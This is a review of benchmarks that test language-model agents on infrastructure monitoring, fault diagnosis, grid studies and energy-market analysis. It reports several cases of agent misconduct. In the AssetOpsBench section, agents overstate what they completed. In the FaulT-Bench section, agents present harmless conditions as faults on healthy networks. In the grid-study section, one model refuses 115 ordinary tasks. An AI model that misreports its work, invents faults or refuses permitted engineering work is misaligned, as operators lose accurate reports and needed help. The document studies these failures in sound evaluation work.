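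Building equipment is an imperfect stand-in for critical infrastructure. Cooling failures can shut down a data centre or endanger hospital patients, and the benchmark includes computer-room air conditioners and backup power supplies. However, nearly half of its rules concern air handlers, where a wrong repair often wastes some energy and a few hours of a technician's time. The programme mainly aimed to cut energy use by 5 to 15 per cent and reduce maintenance hours. When De Silva and colleagues ranked models by the savings attached to their correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A grid or water company would need a similar ranking based on the harm from wrong answers, but the rules don't include information about that harm.

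Skill on one kind of equipment may not carry over to another. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and judged none of the models ready for industry adoption. One model diagnosed air-handler faults with nearly 100 per cent accuracy but needed separate training for chillers and other equipment. The training experiments in *DiagnosticIQ* are more encouraging. After training on air-handler questions, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 66.9 to 80.3 per cent on questions about the other kinds of equipment. But those questions have the same format and authors as the training set, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would do better on a substation.

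The method may transfer to infrastructure better than the scores do. De Silva and colleagues also ran their software on 28 air-handler rules from another source and produced about 400 more questions. A utility could try this with its alarm-response procedures if the procedures state conditions precisely enough for software to parse.

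## Tests of monitoring and early warning built from operating records

DiagnosticIQ's questions contain no history, so a model never has to work out how a machine reached its present state. Operating records contain that history, and researchers can turn the past events in them into test cases. Utilities and network companies keep alarms, sensor readings, work orders and trouble tickets (reports of a problem from customers or staff), often for many years. But they keep these records to run and repair equipment, so the records often lack the information needed for an answer key.

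### From a record to a test case

In a hypothetical example, a technician replaces a worn pump bearing on 14 March and closes the work order. The pump's vibration had been rising since 20 February, and an alarm sounded on 10 March. To turn this event into a test of early warning, a benchmark author gives the model only the readings, alarms and work orders up to 5 March and asks whether a fault is developing, and which one. The correct answer is bearing wear, because that is what the technician found. If the record ran to 11 March, it would include the alarm, and the case would test monitoring instead.

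An answer key built from work orders is only as reliable as the work orders. A technician in a hurry may replace the bearing and the shaft coupling together, and then the record doesn't show which one was at fault. An entry such as "restarted, now OK" gives no cause. If a vibration stops after a single repair, that is good evidence of the cause, much better than a fault code that somebody picked from a menu to close the ticket.

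Hindsight can get into a case even when its records are carefully cut off at a set time. A ticket from 5 March may include a fault category that somebody added on 14 March, and many databases keep only the latest version. The person writing the case also knows how the event ended. If she includes the vibration sensor and leaves out forty others, she reveals which sensor matters. And if every case ends in a failure, a model can score well by always predicting one, so the test also needs periods when nothing went wrong, especially ones in which the vibration rose and then settled.

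Good maintenance can also cause a test to count correct warnings as false alarms. Suppose the staff notice the rising vibration and grease the bearing on 1 March. The pump never fails, so the record shows no failure, and a model that gave a correct warning on 28 February is marked down.

Serious events are also rare, and few companies publish their records. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or other operational context. Only 53 mentioned failure modes, usually one or two each.

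Researchers can generate cases instead of taking them from operating records. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026) contains about 1,470 conversations between an engineer and an agent, generated from 49 templates. For each template, the researchers drew 30 sets of network readings from fixed ranges, such as a download speed of 4 to 15 megabits per second. This takes little effort, but a template includes only the complications its writer thought of.

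### Tracing alarms to a cause

When a mobile phone base station loses power, many pieces of equipment can raise alarms at once, and an engineer has to find the cause. *TN-AutoRCA* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns this task into a benchmark, TN-RCA530, whose 530 cases use equipment layouts and alarms from working base stations.

To deal with unconfirmed causes, the researchers, from ZTE and China Mobile, started from a known cause, such as a failed external power supply, and used the layout and experts' rules to trace the alarms it would trigger. They then reasoned from those alarms to possible causes, classing a case as simple if the alarms pointed to one cause and difficult if several were plausible. By this definition, 501 of the 530 cases are difficult. The model receives a map of the equipment, the alarms and the candidate causes, and has to identify the true cause.

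Every case therefore has a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on the rules. If the experts overlooked one sign of a power failure, the benchmark omits it.

Wu and colleagues score answers by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the causes named by the model that are correct, and recall is the share of the true causes that it names. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

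Qwen3-235B, the best of the nine models tested, had an F1 score of 62.5 per cent. It named 97 per cent of the true causes (recall), but only 46 per cent of the causes it named were correct (precision).

The nine models scored between 50 and 60 per cent on the difficult cases. A program that listed every plausible cause would score 67 per cent if each case had two and 50 per cent if each had three. The models may therefore have done little to choose between the causes, although that choice matters most to an engineer deciding where to send a repair crew.

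The simple cases may contain a few errors. Six of the nine models scored exactly 86.2 per cent on them, which is 25 out of 29. If all six missed the same four cases, the answer key for those four is worth rechecking.

Wu and colleagues also report a score of 91.8 per cent for their own system, Auto-RCA. A language model wrote a diagnostic program, the system ran it on all 530 cases, and the model revised the program based on its errors. The final score comes from the same 530 cases, so it does not show how well the program would diagnose new faults.

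For the part of TeleCom-Bench that comes from live networks, Xiao and colleagues had more direct confirmation, because they kept a case only if the proposed change improved the network. (A change can still work for reasons that the diagnosis got wrong.) They split each job into six steps and tested eight models on each step separately:

| Step | Items | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
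| Recognise what the engineer is asking for | 2,174 | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Pick out details such as equipment names | 365 | 81.3% | 99.7% |
| Check in the data whether the event happened | 146 | 13.0% | 81.9% |
| Call the right tools | 585 | 45.5% | 94.1% |
| Diagnose the root cause | 983 | 26.6% | 71.5% |
| Produce a solution | 983 | 4.7% | 30.7% |

Xiao and colleagues report a score of about 30 per cent for solutions in their summary, but this is the best model's score, not a typical one. Qwen3-235B was the best model at diagnosis and the worst at solutions.

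Small losses at each step also add up. Doubao-pro, which had the highest score for solutions, would complete only about 12 per cent of jobs correctly from start to finish if its errors at the six steps were independent. But the scoring may understate the models' ability, because Xiao and colleagues required an exact match with the key on these tasks, so a different solution counts as wrong even if it would have worked.

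### Making the model look for evidence

Unlike these two benchmarks, which supply the data, *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to gather it themselves. Fifteen senior telecom engineers, with about 20 years' experience on average, wrote the cases from real maintenance work. They recorded the output of diagnostic commands on equipment from several manufacturers. The agent reads a description of the problem and sends commands, and the software replays the recorded outputs. In 126 cases, the agent must name the faulty device, the affected part and the cause. In another 108, it must reconstruct the route traffic takes through the network.

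Other experts attempted every case without seeing the answer. The researchers dropped a case if these experts and its author still disagreed on the answer or the evidence after revisions. They kept 234 of the 359 candidates, including 154 revised cases. This review makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it probably also removes the ambiguous faults that give engineers the most trouble.

For the human baseline, five experts divided the final cases among themselves and spent 40 to 60 minutes on each.

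| Who took the test | Root cause correct | Route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Code | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with HermesAgent | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with HermesAgent | 17.5% | 26.9% |

OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5, so the gap between the best agent and the experts may now be smaller.

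The agents did worst on network interfaces that somebody had switched off, a fault that sounds easy. No agent solved more than 3 of the 28 cases. Those cases contain 60 switched-off interfaces, and a case counts as solved only if the agent finds every fault, so an agent that stopped after finding the first would fail most cases.

In 19 cases, the command that would have revealed the fault directly was unavailable, so the agents had to infer the cause from other readings. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of these cases, and 14 when Yan and colleagues made the direct evidence available. Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 either way, so although it is the weaker model overall, it was better at working from indirect evidence in these cases.

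Yan and colleagues also compared each agent's commands with a list of checks that the experts considered necessary. GPT-5.5 left out at least one check in 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses. An engineer would have reason to distrust a diagnosis that skips a check meant to rule out another cause. However, each list follows a single route to the answer, so an agent that reasoned soundly by another route could lose marks, even though the researchers tried to exclude cases with equivalent commands.

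### When the ticket is wrong

CTBench's root-cause cases all contain a fault, but a real help desk also gets complaints about equipment that works. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such complaints. They wrote tickets for 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks, which run real routing software on virtual devices. In 80 scenarios, the network has a fault and the ticket describes its symptoms accurately. In 48, the network has a fault but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the other 72, the network is healthy but the ticket reports a fault.

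Three agents handled the first two groups about equally well. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A real fault leaves evidence, which the agents found even when the ticket was wrong. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.82, and the agents reported a fault in 17 per cent of the runs in which they gave an answer.

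In the logs, the agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept searching until they found some harmless condition to present as the cause. Two of the agents, SADE and Claude Code, use the same language model and basic tools, but SADE adds a set of diagnostic playbooks. SADE reported faults on healthy networks in 24 per cent of its answered runs, compared with 11 per cent for Claude Code. The playbooks may have given it more ways to find something suspicious.

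Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the 72 false tickets without changing the networks:

| Ticket about a healthy network | Answered runs that reported a fault |
|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% |
| Non-technical, confident about the cause | 16% |
| The same, but unsure of the cause | 35% |
| Unsure, with addresses and device names removed | 47% |

A confident but mistaken user did less harm than a vague one, probably because an agent can test a definite claim and reject it. Claude Code was the most sensitive to wording. With the vaguest tickets, it reported a fault in 74 per cent of the runs it answered, and it reached its step limit without answering in 49 per cent of all runs.

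The researchers wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, so the exact percentages may not apply to a particular help desk. The comparison between versions is still sound, since only the wording changed. It also suggests an easy improvement to other benchmarks, which could add healthy systems and accept "nothing is wrong" as an answer.

### Sensor data and work orders from industrial equipment

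AssetOpsBench brings several kinds of record together. The version that Patel and colleagues describe has 141 scenarios about four chillers and two air handlers at a data centre. Agents can search 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how equipment fails and about 4,200 work orders that span 11 years. The benchmark has since grown. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, count 467 scenarios in the larger public release:

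| Subject | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The original tasks on sensors, failures, forecasts and work orders | 152 |
| Monitoring rules and anomaly detection | 120 |
| Matching failure modes with sensors | 88 |
| Prognostics, including remaining life and fault type | 75 |
| Condition of hydraulic pumps | 17 |
| Predictive maintenance of compressors | 15 |

In one of the original scenarios, a user asks how much energy Chiller 9 will consume in the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller was not running from 20 to 25 April, so its power reading was zero. To match the answer key, the agent must find the right sensor, notice the zeros and explain that it has too little data for a forecast. This is a useful test of abstention, although an engineer might reasonably forecast zero consumption unless someone restarts the chiller.

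GPT-4.1, the best of seven models, completed 65 per cent of the 141 tasks when it could choose each step as it went, but only 38 per cent when it had to plan all the steps in advance. Real investigations often change direction after the first reading, so a fixed plan suits them poorly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

Patel and colleagues used the language model Llama 4 Maverick to grade the answers because it agreed with human experts more often than GPT-4.1 did on a sample of 40 tasks. But it was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. Its score rose from 59 to 66 per cent, just above GPT-4.1's, after the researchers let agents ask for clarification. An automated review of 881 runs also found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed, a serious fault in an assistant that reports to an operator.

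Results from one set of equipment did not carry over well to another. In additional tests, agents solved nearly all of 42 scenarios from a maintenance system already in use, but only 26.7 per cent of 15 scenarios about compressor faults on metro trains.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose company makes a graph database, show how much a score can depend on the way the data is stored. On an earlier set of 139 scenarios, GPT-4's score rose from 65 per cent to 82 or 83 when it wrote queries for their database instead of searching through documents. They also wrote a program with no language model, using rules for these particular kinds of question. It passed 99 per cent of the scenarios, although 53 of its 139 answers did not use the equipment data. A system can therefore score well on a public, fixed set of questions because its developers knew the questions, rather than because it can monitor the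 equipment.

### Can language models detect anomalies in sensor readings?

In AssetOpsBench, the language model calls a separate forecasting model to analyse sensor data. Researchers have also tried giving the readings directly to the language model. One method writes the numbers out as text, but this can split a value into fragments and lose the connections between sensors.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, tried a different method. They fed the readings from each moment into a language model as one unit and took the numbers that the model produced internally. They then passed these to an isolation forest, a simple statistical method for finding unusual data. It splits the data at random until each point is alone. An unusual point usually needs fewer splits, and its anomaly score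 is

*s* = 2^(−*αh*)

where *h* is the average number of splits and *α* is a scaling constant. Fewer splits give a higher score.

The test used four datasets: computer servers, a pump system, a water treatment testbed and a water distribution testbed. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal period gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On average, the isolation forest worked better with the language models' output than with the raw readings. But Hermary and colleagues then replaced each model's trained weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned from text:

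| Model | Average with trained weights | Average with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Phi-3 | 56.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 61.5% | 60.0% |

Three of the four language models did slightly better with random weights than with their trained ones. The improvement over raw readings seems to come from the way these networks combine numbers, not from any knowledge of pumps or water. AnomalyTransformer, a smaller program designed and trained for anomaly detection, averaged 73 per cent on the same datasets. On the water distribution testbed it scored 53 per cent, and the trained language models all averaged below 50.

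The language models in this study are small and old by current standards, and a frontier model that could read a maintenance log along with the graph might do much better. But based on these results, a utility has no reason to replace an ordinary detector with a language model that reads only numbers.

Hermary and colleagues built the isolation forest from the whole test period, but a detector in a plant has only past readings. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with other methods not strictly fair. They also counted a period as abnormal if any moment in it was abnormal, so a detector could get full credit for flagging a period even if the readings showed no trouble until the fault began.

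### Scoring lead time

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the failure. A water company that needs two days to obtain a new bearing gains little from a warning two hours ahead. The tests in this section differ in how they treat false alarms, but their main scores do not include lead time:

| Test | Situation at the start | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TN-RCA530 | Alarms have sounded | Wrong causes lower the score, but every case has a fault | Not scored |
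| TeleCom-Bench | An engineer has made a request | Not scored separately | Not scored |
| CTBench | A fault or a route to investigate | Wrong causes count as errors, but no root-cause case is healthy | Not scored |
| FaulT-Bench | A user has complained | Scored on 72 healthy networks | Not scored |
| AssetOpsBench, original tasks | A user has asked a question | Not scored separately | Not scored |
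| Hermary and colleagues' test | Continuous readings | Included in the overall measures | Not scored |

The 88 AssetOpsBench scenarios on failure modes and sensors contain only questions about warning signs, such as which sensor would reveal a given failure. The 75 prognostics scenarios are closer to early warning because some are about how long equipment will last.

For the pump in the invented example, an author could measure lead time by ending the record 30, 14, 7 and 2 days before the failure and running the model on each version. A warning would count only if it came at least two days ahead and named a fault that was already developing. Without the second condition, a lucky guess would count. The author would also have to run the model on healthy periods, because a model that gives a warning every day always achieves the longest possible lead time.

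### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a detector checks each machine once a day, and one fault is developing per 1,000 equipment-days (one machine observed for one day is one equipment-day). It detects 90 per cent of developing faults and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of healthy days. The share of its warnings that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of equipment-days with a developing fault, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Over 100,000 equipment-days, the same detector gives very different results in operation and on a test set in which half of the days have faults:

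| | In operation | On a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a developing fault | 100 | 50,000 |
| Correct warnings | 90 | 45,000 |
| Healthy days | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 1,000 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 4.3% | 97.8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A utility that saw only the second column could expect nearly every warning to be real, then find that about 24 out of 25 were false.

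With 500 machines, the staff would get about ten warnings a day, but a real one only about every two days. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the staff investigate only half of the warnings, chosen at random, they will catch 45 per cent of the faults instead of 90.

In this example, reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent would increase the share of warnings that are real only from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 1 per cent would raise that share to 8.3 per cent. For half of the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09 per cent.

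Test authors can still include far more faults than occur in practice, and they usually have to. At the rate in this example, ten machines would produce only about 40 developing faults in 11 years, and a detection rate of 90 per cent measured on 40 faults has a margin of error of about nine points. But authors should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that each utility can combine them with its own rate of faults. Utilities can't use the share of warnings that are correct on a balanced set in this way.

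Measuring the false-alarm rate requires records from a long, unselected stretch of ordinary operation, including start-ups, maintenance and sensor replacements, because these can look like faults. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.09 per cent, a tester would need more than 3,300 healthy equipment-days with no false alarms. In practice the number would be higher, since one badly calibrated sensor can cause false alarms for many days in a row.

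A language model might be more useful for checking another detector's warnings than for producing its own, because it can compare them with work orders and shift logs. Suppose an agent confirms 90 per cent of the real warnings in the example and wrongly confirms 17 per cent of the false ones, the rate at which the agents in FaulT-Bench reported faults after a standard false ticket. About 19 per cent of the warnings that reached the staff would then be real, instead of 4.3 per cent, but the whole system would detect 81 per cent of faults instead of 90. If the agent wrongly confirmed 47 per cent of the false warnings, the rate for the vaguest tickets, only 8 per cent of the warnings that reached the staff would be real. These figures are only illustrative, because networks and pumps differ, but they suggest that a detector should report which sensor changed, when and by how much, which the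 agent can check, and not just that something is wrong with the pump.

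## Planning and grid studies checked by solvers or expert answers

Most answer keys for planning tests are calculated, because no operating record can show how a grid would behave with a line that hasn't been built. The correct answer is the result of running a power-flow solver on a computer model of the network. Many questions about electricity markets have no single calculated answer, so those tests rely on practitioners' answers and use language models to grade responses.

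### How a solver produces an answer key

A network model lists the buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect), the lines between them, and each line's electrical properties and rating. The solver takes this model, plus how much power each generator produces and each customer uses, and finds the voltages at which the power arriving at every bus equals the power leaving it. It starts from a guess and corrects it until the remaining error is negligible. Engineers call this calculation an AC power flow. A DC power flow is a faster approximation that assumes normal voltage at every bus and ignores losses.

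In an invented example, three identical lines join buses A, B and C in a triangle. A generator at A produces 90 MW, and customers at B use all of it. The route through C has twice the impedance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power, with 30 MW going through C and 60 MW going directly. If each line is rated at 65 MW, the correct answer to "Is any line over its limit?" is no.

Two engineers who run the same study on the same file will get the same number, so they won't disagree about the answer, unlike the practitioners who disagreed with DiagnosticIQ's answer key. A question writer can also create a new question within seconds by changing a load and solving again.

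But an error in the file can make the key wrong. Suppose the file gives line A–C twice its true impedance. The solver then puts 67.5 MW on the direct line, the key changes to yes, and a model that reasons correctly about the real grid is marked wrong. The type of solver matters too. A DC power flow can't reveal a dangerously low voltage, because it assumes that voltage is normal everywhere on the grid.

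A mistake can also go unnoticed if the answer key and the system under test use the same software. PFAgent, a system described in the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), gets its power flows from the open-source solver pandapower, which also produced its answer key. A close match shows that the agent set up the case and called the solver properly, but not that the solver or the network data are right.

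Trashchenkov (2026) found an error of this kind in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*. The benchmark has 41 types of engineering task, each with a program that recomputes the result. In one, the agent has to locate a fault from customer complaints and from indicators that register fault current. All three agents tested named the same section of line, and the program marked them wrong even though they were right. It wrongly required an indicator at the far end of the faulty section to register a current that would never reach it. The reference solution came from the same code, so the error did not show up in the benchmark's own checks. Trashchenkov now recommends suspecting a defect when every agent fails a task in the same way, though one battery-scheduling task that all three failed turned out to be sound.

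### Grid questions without a solver

In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) tested language models on doing such calculations themselves. They wrote 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, and gave them to ten models without tools. The answer keys came from Python solvers for the numerical and limit-checking questions, and from the network layout or the evidence in the question for the rest. Two of the researchers prepared the keys independently and compared them.

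| Category | What the model has to do | Average of ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Calculate a quantity or find the best decision | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Network layout | Say which parts are connected | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Limits | Name every violated limit and the equipment affected | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premises | Reject a wrong assumption but accept a sound one | 55.25% | 87.5% |
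| Abstention | Decline if information is missing, otherwise answer | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| All | | 39.35% | 73.5% |

The average of 39.35 per cent reflects the choice of models more than what language models can do. Six of the ten have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and those six average about 27 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 61 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B scored 55. Even GPT-5.4, the best of the ten, is no longer a current model.

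Limit checking was the hardest category. GPT-5.4 got 25 of the 40 questions right, and GPT-5.1, the next best, got 13. Many of these questions require an AC power flow, which the models had to work out in text, and an answer was wrong if it missed or invented a single violation. Engineers would not check limits this way, so the result matters mainly for an assistant that is supposed to run a solver but sometimes answers without doing so, because its answer may look as convincing as one based on a solver.

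In one abstention question, a line with no losses connects two buses with voltages of 1.00 and 1.01, and the model has to say which way active power flows. This is unanswerable because the direction depends on the phase angles of the two voltages, which are not given. On average, the models responded correctly to 41 per cent of the 21 unanswerable questions and 78 per cent of the 19 answerable ones. The prompt did not tell them that they could decline, although an operator wouldn't usually tell them either.

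The overall abstention score does not show this difference because it combines 19 answerable questions with 21 unanswerable ones. A model that never declined could still score 47.5 per cent by answering all 19 correctly, and one that always declined would score 52.5 per cent. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report the two kinds of question separately for each model. However, GPT-5.4 made only five mistakes in the category, so it correctly declined at least 16 of the 21 unanswerable questions, or 76 per cent. The weakness is therefore much worse in the small models that a utility might run on its own computers.

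### Adding a solver and a correct map

In a separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a solver. In each of 40 new scenarios, the task was to place one to three small generators on a local network to reduce losses and keep voltages steady. GPT-5.4 proposed placements, the solver calculated their effects, and GPT-5.4 used the results to choose the next ones. Every method with a solver could test at most ten placements.

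| Method | Found the best placement | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% |
| Random choice with solver | 23% | 8.9% |
| Simple rule with solver | 55% | 21.8% |

Choosing options at random and testing them with a solver did slightly better than GPT-5.4 alone, so some of the gain comes from testing ten options and keeping the best. The rest seems to come from the model learning from each round, since the score rose from 42.5 to 70 per cent while the total number of tests stayed the same. A simple rule based on load and position found the best placement as often as GPT-5.4 did in two rounds, but its misses were much larger. The rule took a fraction of a second, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.4.

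Adding verified network connections to the prompt also raised GPT-5.4's score on the 40 layout questions from 70 to 97.5 per cent. Most of the gain came on the 30 questions about standard test networks, where the model otherwise had to recall the connections. It answered 29 of these correctly, up from 19. On the ten questions that already included the connections, its score rose from 9 to 10. A model is unlikely to have memorised a utility's own grid, so the utility should supply the network data every time.

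### Searching for the worst double failures

Engineers also have to decide which cases to run. The N-1 rule covers the loss of single elements, but planners sometimes study the loss of pairs too, and a grid with 10,000 lines has almost 50 million pairs.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) turned this search into a five-stage test. The agent inspects the network, screens the possible failures with rough rankings, validates the most worrying ones with a solver, mitigates the danger by shifting generation, and reports its findings. A hidden program then recomputes everything. The agent gets credit for a dangerous case only if it validated and reported it.

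Their pilot uses a standard 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The agent may validate 80 pairs and report 20. The researchers ran each language model on eight versions of the network with slightly different loads and generation.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs validated and reported | Severity of the worst pair validated, compared with the true worst |
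|---|---|---|
| Rank pairs by how heavily loaded the lines already are | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96% |
| Combine three rankings | 22.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 90% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 93% |
| Command-R | 1.9% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 83% |

The models had access to the ranking that beat them all. GPT-5.5 would have scored 51.9 per cent by validating the first 80 pairs on that list and reporting the worst 20. Qwen3.5 apparently worked through another list, which is based on an approximate calculation of the flows after a failure. That list was hardly better than chance here, although its method sounds more scientific. GPT-5.5's results also varied a lot between versions of the same network, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so acting on a single run would be risky.

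Command-R validated 13 per cent of the worst pairs but failed for a different reason, as it submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. None of the four models tried to shift generation, although the tool was available. A scripted method that shifted generation reduced the severity of the worst cases by about 8 per cent.

The pilot uses a DC power flow, so it can't detect voltage problems. It classes 52 pairs as dangerous but lets the agent report only 20. Even a perfect report would omit 32, so the benchmark's measure of missed dangers can't fall below 62 per cent in this pilot. A computer could check all 1,035 pairs on such a small network, so the limit of 80 checks stands in for the difficulty of a larger grid.

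### Checking the study as well as the answer

Grid Agents, a company that sells AI tools for grid connection work, combined tasks from eight published benchmarks into a suite of 519. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, used it to compare the company's own product, Grid Studio, with other systems. They sort the tasks into five levels by how much work comes before the answer:

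| Level | What the task requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Run one study on the network as published | Find the loading of a transformer in a 9,241-bus network |
| L2 | Make stated changes first | Scale the load at two buses, then find the voltage at a third |
| L3 | Work out what to change | Find the most heavily loaded line, take it out of service, then find a transformer's loading |
| L4 | Rebuild a published operating point of 20 to 261 values | Set eleven loads, three generators' output and four voltages, remove a generator, then find one voltage |
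| L5 | Turn a written requirement into a changed optimisation problem | Raise one load by 80 per cent, change a generator's limit and find the cheapest way to run the grid |

A model can give the correct number without running the right study. Most of the networks are standard ones with published results, so it might remember a value, and many voltages are so close to 1 that it might guess one. Huang and colleagues therefore award a strict pass only if the answer is within tolerance and the record of the agent's work shows the required study on the required state of the grid. In the L4 example, the voltage must be within 0.001 of 0.904925, and the agent must have removed the right generator, entered every stated value, solved an AC power flow after the last change and altered nothing else.

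The overall score is

E = 0.25*c* + 0.25*A* + 0.5*P*

where *A* is the share of tasks with a correct answer and *P* is the share with a strict pass. The closeness term *c* is an average over the tasks. A correct answer has a closeness of 1. For a wrong answer *a* where the key is *g*, closeness is 1 − |*a* − *g*| / max(|*g*|, 1), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose three models have to find the flow on the direct line in the triangle, where the key is 60 MW:

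| Model | Answer | Closeness | Correct | Strict pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the right study | 60 MW | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remembers the answer from a textbook | 60 MW | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Solves the network with the wrong impedance | 67.5 MW | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

The closeness term can give credit to answers that are far off. In the L4 example, a model that guessed a voltage of 1 would be wrong by about 95 times the tolerance and still score 0.23. Scores of around 20 per cent may therefore reflect little more than plausible guesses.

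### Current models with and without tools

Huang and colleagues compared coding agents, which can write and run programs, with models that had only a text description of the network in the prompt. Power-Agent is a coding agent with an open-source solver and written instructions for common studies.

| System | Tools | Score *E* | Strict passes on the 109 tasks above 2,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
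| Grid Studio | The company's own study tools | 99.9% | 108 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 sol | General programming tools | 99.4% | 90 |
| Power-Agent | Programming tools, solver and instructions | 99.4% | 106 |
| Claude Code | General programming tools | 85.4% | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | None | 40.8% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 28.3% | 0 |

GPT-6.1 sol was tested both with and without tools, so its results best show what tools contribute. It scored 99.4 per cent when it could write and run its own programs, and 40.8 per cent without tools. Because the gap is so large, a score without tools is a poor predictor of how an assistant with a solver would perform. Claude Code and Power-Agent also share a model, and the solver and instructions raised its score by 14 points.

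Part of the gap comes from the scoring. To earn a strict pass, a model without tools must write out the solved voltages, which are compared with the researchers' own solution. Writing them out is impractical for a network with thousands of buses. GPT-6.1 sol answered 48 per cent of the tasks correctly, but none of its work on networks with more than 39 buses passed the voltage comparison. Fable 5.1's score is even less informative because the model gave no answer to more than half of the tasks. It ran out of space on 170 and refused another 115.

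Grid Studio's narrow lead deserves some caution because its developer ran the test. When a benchmark required a study that Grid Studio could not do, the developer extended its tools and ran that benchmark again. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the final score therefore partly measures how well Grid Studio was fitted to these tasks. The average also gives each of the eight benchmarks equal weight, so one task from the seven-task switching benchmark counts as much as 50 of the 352 in PowerCodeBench, the largest. The results on big networks are better evidence for Grid Studio, since it leads Codex CLI there by 18 tasks.

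This kind of test can also go out of date quickly, as near-perfect scores on the older benchmarks show. *ProOPF*, the source of the L5 tasks, reported in early 2026 that leading models scored below 30 per cent on its 121 expert-annotated problems. Grid Studio, Codex CLI and Power-Agent all scored 100 per cent on the 19 included in the suite, though those may be easier than the rest. Trashchenkov's strongest agents also came close to the maximum. The best agents with tools have little left to improve on single studies of a well-specified network.

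### Market questions and model judges

Scores are lower on tasks with messier answers. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents Energy Evals, 243 tasks that practitioners based on the work of US electricity market analysts. In some, the agent has to find past prices or the fees for connecting a power station. One of the harder tasks involves a battery in west Texas that earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The agent has to use 15 years of prices to work out how much the battery could cost per megawatt and still return 13 per cent a year.

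Agents could use tools including market databases, regulatory filings and a battery optimiser. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 62 per cent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 57 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 56. Akinpelu and colleagues ran the models with adjustable reasoning effort on a low setting to limit costs. These models might do better on a higher setting, and newer models would probably do better too.

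The researchers also tested the models without the specialised tools on 30 of the harder tasks. Accuracy fell from 54 to 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 48 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 38 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error on 30 tasks are wide, but all seven models did worse without the tools.

Three model judges mark each answer, and the median is the score. For an answer with several parts, a model first extracts up to five facts from the expert's answer, and experts review the list. The judges then count how many of those facts appear in the agent's answer, allowing numbers to differ by a set tolerance, such as 10 per cent. They also rate the agent's method and its sources. With this scoring, the researchers can test explanations of market rules, which a power-flow solver could not mark.

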